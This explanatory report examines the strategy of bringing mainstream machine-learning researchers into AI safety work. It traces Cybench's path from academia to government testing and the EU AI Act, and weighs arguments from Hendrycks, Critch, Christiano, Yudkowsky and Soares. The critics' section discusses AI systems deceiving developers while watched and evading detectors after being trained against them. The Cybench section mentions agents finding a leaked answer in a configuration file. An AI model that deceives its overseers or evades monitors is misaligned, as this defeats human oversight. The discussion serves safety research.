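# Getting mainstream researchers to adopt AI safety tools as preparation for advanced AI

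## What the strategy is and how machine learning research works

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are built with it. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend roughly this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and argue against the habit of reserving the term for work on catastrophes from future systems. On their account, a project on biased software belongs to the field as much as a project on bioweapons does.

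Most machine learning researchers did not enter the field because of safety. These mainstream researchers work in universities, companies and government, publish at a handful of large conferences, and mostly want to build systems that work better. One strategy for reducing the risks of AI is to get them, and the institutions that pay them, to do safety work now. Its advocates worry most about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, which they expect to be years away. They want tested tools, trained people and agreed procedures to be in place by the time those systems arrive.

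In this report, a safety tool is any method, dataset, test or piece of software meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or to show how likely harm is. A norm is a practice that members of a community expect of one another, whether or not a law requires it. For example, publishing safety test results alongside a new model was a norm among several developers before any law required it.

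### One test's route from a university towards the law

In August 2024 Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University published *Cybench*, a test of how well AI systems can hack. It uses 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, where security specialists break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a secret string of text (the "flag"). The AI system gets a short description and some files. It types commands on an isolated computer, reads the output, tries again, and finally submits a string. A program gives a 1 if the string is correct and a 0 if it isn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. Zhang and colleagues also split the tasks into smaller questions, such as which file leaks the password, to measure how far a system got even when it failed.

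They measured each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team had needed in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Of the eight models they tested, the best solved only tasks that had taken a human team 11 minutes or less when it wasn't given the smaller questions as hints. That left many harder tasks for future models to solve, and the team intended the test to stay relevant for years.

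The US government was using Cybench within four months. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes as they were then called, reported their pre-release tests of OpenAI's model o1. The UK institute used 47 challenges of its own choosing, while the US institute used Cybench and gave each model ten attempts at each task. o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks at least once, against 35% for the best earlier model tested. The institutes cautioned against reading the results as an indication of whether o1 was safe or fit for release.

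Companies also ran Cybench. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included it in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards). In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved every task it tried in all ten attempts. The company had run only 35 of the 40 tasks, for technical reasons, but it concluded that the test no longer gave enough information about the best models. Because of the model's overall hacking ability, which included finding unknown flaws in real programs, Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, mainly to partners who would use it to secure their own software.

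Meanwhile the European Union had made such testing a legal duty. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm across the European market. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and must document adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* dates these duties from 2 August 2025 and lists others, such as notifying the Commission and reporting incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter set a minimum standard far above industry practice at the time.

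### Known, used, binding

People who say that a field has "adopted" a safety tool may mean any of three degrees of adoption. A tool is known when people cite it, used when they work with it, and binding when its result can stop or change a decision.

Cybench was known almost at once and was in use by December 2024. One sign of real use is that people found faults they would have missed if they had only cited the paper. The American institute had to adapt the software to its own systems and fix bugs in some of the challenges before it could test o1. The institute, now called CAISI, later discovered that AI agents had found the solution to one task in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. Anthropic found grading errors that had marked correct answers as wrong.

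It is much less clear whether Cybench ever became binding. The two institutes said they were not judging whether o1 should be released, and Anthropic gave broader reasons for holding back Mythos Preview. A Cybench score may have influenced someone's private deliberations, but neither case shows that a decision depended on it.

The European law is binding, but it requires a kind of test rather than a particular one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the duties, up to recalling a model, only from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By the time enforcement began, Anthropic had already decided that Cybench was no longer a useful measure of its best model, and other organisations were building replacements. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)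 reported that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had released a harder set of hacking tasks in late June, and in September Anthropic was highlighting results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The duty to test therefore became enforceable at about the time Cybench stopped being useful, so anyone asking whether "the tool" succeeded has to say whether they mean the required kind of testing or Cybench.

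The degrees also vary from place to place. A test can decide releases at one company while researchers at another merely know its name.

### Papers, conferences and benchmarks

Machine learning researchers send nearly all their papers to a few large annual conferences, whereas in many sciences the important papers appear in journals. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR take papers on all kinds of machine learning, CVPR covers computer vision, and ACL covers language. The field moves so fast that authors usually post a preprint first, a version that anyone can read online before other scientists have checked it. A paper may have influenced other people's work months before a conference accepts it.

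Acceptance depends on peer review. A few anonymous researchers, many of them early in their careers, read and score the paper, and a committee decides. The process is noisy. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other had accepted. A lottery with the same acceptance rate would have given 77.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but by less than one would hope. Jobs and grants still depend on these decisions, so a doctoral student takes a real risk by picking a safety topic that reviewers don't recognise as a contribution. Anyone who wants to bring mainstream researchers into safety has to account for that risk.

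Reviewers recognise a better score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. The classic example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels saying what is in them. In 2012 a neural network (a program made of many simple units that adjusts the strengths of the connections between them during training) beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and within a few years most of the field had changed its methods. A benchmark turns a vague aim into a number and lets an unknown researcher show in one line of a table that a new method beats the old ones. However, researchers can choose which scores to report, so a paper can report a record on one measure while the method gets worse on another.

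If benchmarks direct the field's effort, people who want more effort on safety can build safety benchmarks. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes early attempts. One was AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments in which a program moves around a grid and can, for example, cheat to collect its reward or damage something on the way to its goal. The leading algorithms of the time did very poorly. Researchers responded with new methods, some of which penalise a program for the size of its effect on its surroundings, but Burden thought the benchmarks still needed much more work before they could make AI safe. Cybench is also a safety benchmark, but a high score on it is a bad sign.

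Rising costs have changed who can run which experiments. A chart that Burden reproduces shows the computing power behind record-setting systems doubling about every two years from 1960 to 2010, and then roughly every six to ten months. Few universities can afford to keep up. The most expensive experiments, especially training the largest language models, have moved to companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A university group can still write 40 hacking tasks and run them on models that are already on sale, as the Stanford team did. But it can't train such a model itself, and it can study one before release only if the company gives it access. Even the two government institutes had only a limited period with o1, and they wrote that more time and resources would have allowed clearer conclusions. The strategy therefore has to reach companies and governments as well as universities.

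### Preference training

Preference training comes up in almost every argument about whether mainstream research helps with safety. A language model first learns only to continue text, which does not make it helpful or polite. In preference training, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

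Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that preference training is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. The method therefore depends on people's ability to judge a model's work. If the work becomes too difficult to judge, their preferences stop being a reliable guide, and researchers are looking for ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. Preference training also makes a model much more pleasant to use, so people disagree about whether it is a safety tool or product development, though it is plausibly both.

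### From an open letter to government institutes

People worried about machines escaping human control before the field existed, but Burden describes the work on this problem before 2014 as largely theoretical. Much of it came from a small group outside mainstream machine learning. Then neural networks began to succeed at one task after another, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a wider public.

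In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter on research priorities. It called for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and many well-known AI researchers signed. The letter showed goodwill but gave graduate students little specific to work on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, was more specific when it appeared in June 2016. It described five problems using an imaginary cleaning robot, such as how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase in its path or from turning off its vision so that it doesn't see any mess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

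Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in September 2021. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. In the 2021 paper, the four laid out a longer list of research areas for academic readers. They deliberately left out a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) because, as Hendrycks explained afterwards, many of these readers would not have been receptive to it.

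Less than two years later, that reticence had largely gone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But signing a statement takes little effort and is not evidence of what the signatory will work on.

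Governments began to build their own capacity in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Japan, Canada and South Korea set up theirs in 2024. The British and American institutes continued their work but dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reported in 2026 that the British institute had twice had to revise its estimate of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February, and the next models improved faster than that.

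### Three views of the strategy

People who accept this history still disagree about what to do next. Advocates of the strategy argue that tools, expertise and good habits take years to develop, so the researchers likely to build advanced AI should acquire them well before they need them. Critics reply that mainstream safety work addresses easier problems than the one that matters, or speeds up AI as a side effect. According to Burden, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, assumes that controlling advanced AI is very hard and will require rigorous mathematics that nobody has yet. Others would rely mainly on established safety engineering, applying methods already used for aircraft and power stations and passing laws that require developers to use them.

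## The case for preparing through mainstream research

The advocates' case comes mainly from three pieces of writing. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, the first employee of the Center for AI Safety, published "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts for readers who already worried about existential risk ("x-risk"). *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes much of the same argument to academic researchers. Andrew Critch had earlier asked which existing fields of computer science would do most to prevent a catastrophe, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020).

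Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to reach mainstream researchers partly because they expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become so expensive that only a few people would direct them. Those people might well be among the leading machine learning researchers of 2022, most of whom had little sympathy for safety work. Hendrycks and Woodside also admired the field's record of solving technical problems once they were well defined, from colouring old photographs to predicting the shapes of proteins.

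Hendrycks and Mazeika think researchers can prepare for advanced AI without knowing how it will work. They compare this to saving for retirement, which people do without knowing what the world will be like decades later.

### What outlasts a change of methods

If advanced AI works quite differently from today's systems, today's safety methods may be useless for it. Hendrycks and Woodside accept much of this. They use the word "tsunamis" for events in which a new technique makes nearly all earlier work irrelevant. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, did this to almost all earlier techniques for processing text. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, did the same to a large part of computer vision.

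Hendrycks and Woodside ask the reader to imagine somebody in the late 2000s who worried about AI safety. That person could hardly have invented an algorithm still in use in 2022, but they could have collected a dataset or trained students. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more safety professors in 2022, training students of their own. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that, unlike most algorithms, datasets, research communities and safety culture (the attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organisation treats danger) remain useful when methods change.

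ImageNet is a good example of a dataset that stayed useful, since it was built before neural networks took over computer vision. But it measured general ability, and a safety dataset may depend more on how a particular kind of system fails. The claim about people is harder to check. A student who learns to do research on a safety project may later use that skill to make models more capable, and a research community can survive while its members lose interest in the original problem.

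If people and culture are what lasts, a project whose method fails may still have been worth funding because a doctoral student learned from it. That's reasonable up to a point, but it makes the strategy hard to refute, since almost any safety project trains someone.

Hendrycks and Woodside drew one practical rule from it that could turn out wrong. They expected the next tsunami to hit reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and warned that it could wipe out the safety methods researchers had built there. They therefore advised newcomers to work on deep learning, which is machine learning that uses large neural networks, and to build up the wider research community at the same time.

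### Early choices

The designers of many early Internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, did not plan for security. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the Internet is still less secure than it could have been, and that this continues to harm its users. Adding a safety feature late is harder than designing it in from the start, and sometimes impossible. Researchers who work on safety early can therefore influence what others later build on their work.

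Hendrycks and Mazeika support this by reporting that about 75% of safety-critical decisions fall early in a system's development. They describe it as an estimate that combines findings from several technologies, but they don't explain how anyone counted the decisions or where "early" ends. The figure comes from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, "System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition". NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives a similar range, 70% to 90%, and specifies the early period more clearly, as the time when engineers develop the concept, define the requirements and settle the overall architecture. The two figures may not be independent, because both come from aerospace and the later one may be based on the earlier. Neither is a measurement that carries over to AI, so it is safer to treat both as engineers' rules of thumb.

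Even a solid figure would not fully support the argument, because it would concern the early development of one system, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika want to influence the early development of a whole field. An aircraft flies for decades, so its designers' first choices constrain everyone who later maintains it. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a feature that comes too late for one model can be part of the next from the start. The comparison with aircraft works better for things that carry over between models, such as the software that connects them to other programs.

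A system that was safe when it was designed can also become unsafe when it or its surroundings change. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a book chapter on safety in large engineering projects, traces many preventable accidents to changes that broke the assumptions behind the original hazard analysis (a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm). Similarly, a model that is safe as a chatbot may not be safe once a company lets it run programs and spend money.

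### What a safety feature costs the developer

A developer deciding whether to include a safety feature will weigh its benefit against its drawbacks, which include the expense and may include a slower or less capable model. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to increase the benefit and reduce the drawbacks before any developer has to make that decision.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million. A tool that halves the chance of the accident is worth $5 million to the developer. If the tool costs $20 million to build and run, the developer leaves it out. If university researchers then find a way to provide the same protection for $4 million, the developer gains $1 million on average by including it, so it does so even if it cares no more about safety than before.

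More generally, a developer that looks only at expected costs will include the tool when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance of the accident, r is the share of that chance which the tool removes, L is the developer's own loss and C is the cost of the tool. With the numbers above, the $20 million tool pays for itself only if p is over 8%, and the $4 million tool only if p is over 1.6%. Nobody can measure p well for a kind of accident that has never happened. A developer that put the chance at 1% would refuse even the cheap version, so lower prices mainly win over developers who already take the danger somewhat seriously.

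The calculation also leaves out everybody except the developer. Suppose the same accident would do $2 billion of damage to other people, who could never make the developer pay for it. Their expected loss is $40 million, and the tool would halve it, saving them $20 million. Counting everyone, the tool is worth $25 million, which is more than its original price of $20 million, but the developer had no financial reason to buy it at that price. A lower price would change that only if it fell below the developer's own benefit of $5 million. A law that made the developer pay for all the damage would have led it to buy the tool at the original price. Such a law can't work for an existential catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns and there might be nobody left to sue it.

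Hendrycks and Mazeika apply similar reasoning to attackers. Removing a weakness from a model increases the resources needed to attack it, which deters some attackers and leaves others with weaker attacks. They count future AI systems among the possible attackers, and they consider making attacks more demanding a more realistic aim than perfect safety.

Proponents also argue that imperfect tools are worth improving. Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. If f is the chance of failure, the number of nines is −log₁₀(f), so each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. Under the simplifying assumption that existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, one more nine would make civilisation last ten times as long on average. The arithmetic is sound, but researchers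 can count nines only for failures common enough to observe, so they can't measure how many nines a tool adds against a catastrophe that has never occurred.

### Ideas at hand in a crisis

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect some of the most important decisions about AI to be made quickly, during a crisis. They draw on the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Friedman saw his job as developing alternatives to existing policies and keeping them available until politicians needed them. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to do the same with safety methods.

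Companies and governments feel little pressure to use safety tools until a crisis, when there is no time left to develop them. A method that still needs three years of work is of little use to a minister who has to act within three weeks, so someone has to develop it beforehand, when few people are asking for it.

Friedman was describing how he understood his own work, which is weak evidence about crises in general. Several ideas may be available at once, and officials in a hurry may pick the simplest, or the one whose supporters they already know, rather than the one researchers tested best. A tool that only specialists have heard of isn't really available in Friedman's sense. If he was right, researchers should spend time explaining their tools to officials and maintaining the software, though they get little credit at conferences for either. The AI incidents of 2026 offer a first chance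 to test the argument.

### Making a demand hard to refuse

Critch adds a political reason to have solutions ready. He uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI developers to bring about or avoid some effect on society. People may demand that AI be fair, for example, or that it not lead to human extinction. When a company meets such a demand, it shows that the demand can be met, which embarrasses any competitor that has claimed otherwise. Critch's example was Twitter's civic integrity policy, which he read as a response to pressure from the company's employees and the public.

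Researchers can supply the same proof before any company does. A law or professional standard usually has to look technically achievable before it can pass. Large companies can easily claim that a demand is unreasonable if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away. That claim is harder to maintain if the algorithms are one year away, and harder still if they already exist, though Critch admitted that a company could go on making it. He wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, and he considered this the most important thing they could do to reduce existential risk. He also insisted that they not exaggerate how complete a solution is, because the argument relies on people trusting researchers about what is feasible.

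Legislators sometimes act before a tool is finished. The EU AI Act requires state-of-the-art testing without naming a test, so it could pass while the tests were still changing. Critch's argument probably matters most for demands specific enough that a company could call them impossible.

Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected in the comments under Critch's essay that it treated demands for governance as good by default, when some are bad. Established companies sometimes gain influence over their regulator and end up with rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers, and a tool that makes regulation feasible makes that kind feasible too. Filan also criticised Critch's praise for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Critch replied that he valued the law because it had started a process of governments weighing in on what technology companies may design their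 systems to do. This explains why a flawed law might still be progress, but not how researchers can tell which demands deserve their help. Filan thought existential safety was a relatively easy case, because nearly everyone wants to survive, and giving more people a say over AI companies would probably help.

### Anomaly detection from start to finish

Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as their main example throughout their argument. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike what a system has encountered before. Suppose a hospital has a program that sorts photographs of skin into ten known conditions. If a doctor gives it a photograph of an eleventh condition, the program will still choose one of the ten. A detector can warn the doctor that the photograph looks unfamiliar, so that a person examines the patient instead.

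Researchers commonly score an anomaly detector by the chance that it rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal input. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. This gives anomaly detection a clear task on which a newcomer can show progress, which is the strategy's first requirement. Hendrycks and Mazeika think that working on anomaly detection also improves researchers' understanding of dangers that nobody anticipated.

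To explain how a detector improves safety, they break risk down as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, reduce exposure by taking safer roads, and reduce vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. A detector mainly reduces exposure, because it lets people step in before a system enters a more dangerous state. It can also trigger an automatic fallback, and it works alongside other safeguards.

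Research on anomaly detection for deep learning began several years before 2022, so Hendrycks and Mazeika count it as an attempt to build in safety early. The head start produced better methods than would otherwise exist, which makes anomaly detection more attractive to developers weighing its benefits and drawbacks. They suggest that in a future crisis, the methods could be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require them. They add that researchers can improve detectors without making the underlying model much more capable, which matters to people who worry about capabilities externalities (increases in a system's general ability as a side effect of safety research).

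In 2022, researchers knew of anomaly detectors and used them, but a binding requirement was still only a hope. The detectors they had tested were also very different from the ones that advanced AI would require. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that anomaly detection could possibly help catch an AI system that deceives people. Such a system would have a reason to make its behaviour look normal, unlike a photograph of a carpet that a detector has to distinguish from photographs of skin.

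### Why metrics come before persuasion

Hendrycks and Woodside advised against beginning by convincing researchers that advanced AI is dangerous. They wrote in 2022 that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of safety, and that leading researchers tended to dismiss warnings from people who had contributed little to the field. Money wouldn't necessarily persuade researchers, they argued, since many had stayed at universities when companies would have paid them more. Interesting problems on which they could make progress did attract them. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted to start by offering well-defined problems, ready-made research tasks, prizes and funding. They expected safety to become a norm only after many people were doing the work.

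*Devising ML Metrics*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives practical advice on designing benchmarks. A benchmark should usually have at least a few thousand test examples, so that researchers can reliably detect a 1% improvement. It should produce one overall score with a clear minimum and maximum, and current systems should do badly on it, because nobody wants to work on a problem that looks nearly solved. The paper introducing the benchmark should include a simple method and a better one, to show that progress is possible. Scoring shouldn't depend on human judges, because they are expensive and university researchers need ethical approval to involve them. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that one serious fault, such as software that is too hard to run, can be enough to make an otherwise good benchmark fail. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so popular benchmarks tend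 to become more popular.

Cybench spread even though it didn't follow some of this advice. It has 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so it can't detect a 1% improvement. But its most prominent users were government institutes and companies that wanted to know whether a model had become better at hacking, and a coarser measurement was enough for that. The advice seems to suit benchmarks for researchers who compete to publish better methods, and it may matter less for tests that inform a decision about a particular model.

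Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that putting metrics first has a drawback. People who join because the problem is interesting may not care about its original purpose, and the research can drift towards whatever improves the score. A researcher with no interest in catastrophic risk has little reason to notice when a benchmark stops measuring anything dangerous. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers and funders who care about existential risk to stay involved and keep the work relevant. Their plan therefore still needs some people who are convinced of the risk, though far fewer than a plan that starts with persuasion.

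### Which research to encourage

The advocates disagree about what mainstream researchers should work on. Critch gave each of ten existing research areas two scores out of 10, one for how much it helps with existential safety and one for how neglected it was or would become. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
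|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Keep systems reliable in situations unlike their training | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several programs that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from causing unintended changes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
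| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Make systems' decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Find algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Make systems' reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Hold people and companies answerable for what systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |

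Anomaly detection, the example Hendrycks and Mazeika chose to illustrate their strategy, belongs largely to the area in the first row, which Critch had given one of his two lowest scores. He argued that companies will pay for this research anyway because they need robust systems in order to sell them, and that progress will mostly let them release AI sooner. He considered the area worth studying, but thought its researchers rarely reflected on how their work would affect society.

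Commercial funding can't be the whole explanation for the scores, because Critch expected companies to fund interpretability too. He thought its neglect would fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and still gave it 8 for helpfulness. The scores differ because of what progress in each area makes possible. If people can understand a system's reasoning, its developers are less likely to misjudge it, outsiders can hold the developers to account, and rival countries may find it easier to agree on treaties. Critch argues for accountability by comparing technology companies with pharmaceutical companies. A pharmaceutical company needs permission to develop a synthetic virus, must follow safety procedures and has to let outsiders check that it does. In 2020 a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private with no such duties.

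In the comments under Critch's essay, Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop preference training, challenged the low score for robustness. They disagreed about how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough. If the required reliability is 5, to use invented scores, research that makes systems more reliable brings the release date forward, but the released system still scores 5. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might release a system when its reliability and speed add up to 10, and without the research the system would score 5 on each at release. If research adds 2 points of reliability, the total reaches 10 earlier, when the system would otherwise have scored 4 on each. The company then releases a system with a reliability of 6 and a speed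 of 4, so the public gets a safer product earlier.

Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. That isn't always true, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because people could misuse its hacking ability. But one decision doesn't show that Christiano's rule is right in general, and a company in a close race may well behave as Critch expected.

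They also disagreed about preference learning, the field behind preference training. Critch rated it 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to build products and advertisements that people like. More generally, he thought most work on getting an AI system to do what a person wants would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties. Christiano replied that such work has a direct benefit, because very capable AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, and developers can reduce that risk if they can better control what their systems try to do. Critch didn't think this was enough, because many systems that each serve their own user could still produce a result that is bad for everyone.

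### Whether to spread the effort

Given such disagreements, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended backing several kinds of research at once. They compared the field to an investor who holds many assets so that one bad bet doesn't ruin everything. They thought the small community that worked on safety before deep learning safety became popular had put too much of its effort into reinforcement learning.

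One reader, who worked on interpretability, replied under the post that the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors spread their money to reduce variance, or how widely results might differ from the average. They accept a lower average return because losing half of one's savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. For a single catastrophe, only the total probability matters. Suppose one project would certainly lower that probability by 2 percentage points, and another has an even chance of lowering it by 5 points or by nothing. The second project is the better choice despite the risk, because it lowers the probability by 2.5 points on average.

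The objection shows that the analogy fails, but there are other reasons to spread effort. The tenth research group to work on a problem usually adds less than the first did, so at some point a group can add more by working on a neglected problem. The reader accepted this in principle but doubted that a field as small as AI safety had reached that point. The reader also agreed that the field learns which approaches work by trying several.

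Hendrycks and Woodside have a better argument of their own, that the conditions for safety multiply together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that avoiding a catastrophe requires both a working safety method and a developer willing to use it, and that each has an independent 50% chance. The chance of getting both is 25%. Now suppose the field has enough effort to add 50 percentage points in total. If all of it goes into the method, the chance of success becomes 100% × 50%, or 50%. If the field divides it equally, the chance becomes 75% × 75%, or about 56%. Dividing the effort gives a better average result in this example, so the argument doesn't depend on variance.

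That calculation assumes that each bit of effort helps as much as the last. If a safety method gives no protection until it is complete, half the effort may achieve nothing, and the field would do better to concentrate on finishing one method. Advocates of the mainstream strategy are relying on partial progress being useful. Critics who think that controlling advanced AI is a single, very hard problem have much less reason to expect that.

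## The case that mainstream safety work misses the problem or speeds up AI

Critics make two separate complaints about mainstream safety research. They say that it addresses the wrong problem, and that it makes AI more capable or brings it to market sooner. Hendrycks, for example, rejects the first complaint but has spelled out the second more fully than almost anyone.

The best-known critic of the first kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised edition of it. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks present methods won't achieve even that.

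### Why success on today's systems may not count

Engineers usually learn from failure. When a model misbehaves, its developer finds out why and improves the next version. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI system is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, because nobody would be left to fix the mistake. Developers therefore have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

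Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with an example from the history of machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used a fragile component called a sigmoid, until researchers found that a much simpler one worked better. Those researchers had decades to find it. He expects the first attempt to control a superhuman system to rely on similarly fragile methods, because nobody will have had time to find the simple one that works.

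A developer can't avert disaster by building only weak, safe systems, because that doesn't stop others from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky estimates that about five other developers will be able to build a world-ending system within two years of the first.

Yudkowsky thinks many of the problems of superhuman AI don't appear in weaker systems, which would make tests on those systems a poor substitute for failed attempts. For example, an AI system can't behave well just to fool its developers until it understands that it has developers and that they are watching. If this kind of deception emerges about halfway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Yudkowsky presents the halfway point as a guess made in ignorance, and nobody has a way to measure it.

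He has a related worry about detectors. If a tool recognises nine out of ten kinds of deceptive plan inside a model, and the developer trains the model until the tool raises no more alarms, some of the nine may disappear and others may change just enough to escape detection. The tool could never detect the tenth. The model now passes the test, but the developer knows less than before about what is going on inside it. Anomaly detectors would have the same weakness if developers trained a model against them.

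Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2022, called the expected break between weak and strong systems the "sharp left turn". He means a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to have offspring, and for a long time their behaviour fitted that purpose well. Then human abilities grew very fast, mostly through culture instead of genes, and people invented contraception. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that aiming such a system at anything at all is harder than deciding what to aim it at.

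In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Soares examines whether other researchers' proposals would survive the sharp left turn. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to make a highly capable system keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as turning as much matter as possible into diamond. Truth is much harder to define than diamond, which is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, so he thought the proposal assumed a solution to a harder version of the same problem.

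Another proposal close to the mainstream strategy came from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who wanted to sell companies a safety method for ordinary AI, get it into wide use, and gradually upgrade it for advanced systems. They had started with a benchmark of pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so the labels could refer to either. When the program is later shown a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, it should detect the ambiguity and ask a person.

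Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, answered that making an image classifier cautious and making a superhuman system safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He feared that success on the first would give the field a false sense of progress on the second. Soares was more welcoming. He called asking for labels a fine, simple tool and said it would be embarrassing not to try it, but he didn't see how it would help anyone point a superhuman system at the right goal. Armstrong said that after many years he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that new theory was coming from practical experiments.

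### How a field can drift towards easier questions

Yudkowsky also doubts that more researchers would help. He thinks the safety field has selected for people who work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also thinks the field can't recognise real progress, so he expects another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes how this could happen without anybody acting in bad faith. Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice chooses a hard problem, how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its developers can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob chooses an easier problem and gets some small results. He feels encouraged, and his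 funders renew his grant because they can see the results, even though nobody can easily measure whether those results make human survival more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems stay in the field, but only 20% of those on hard problems do. After two years, 32 people are left on easy problems and 2 on hard ones, so about 94% of the remaining field works on easy problems, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problems matter.

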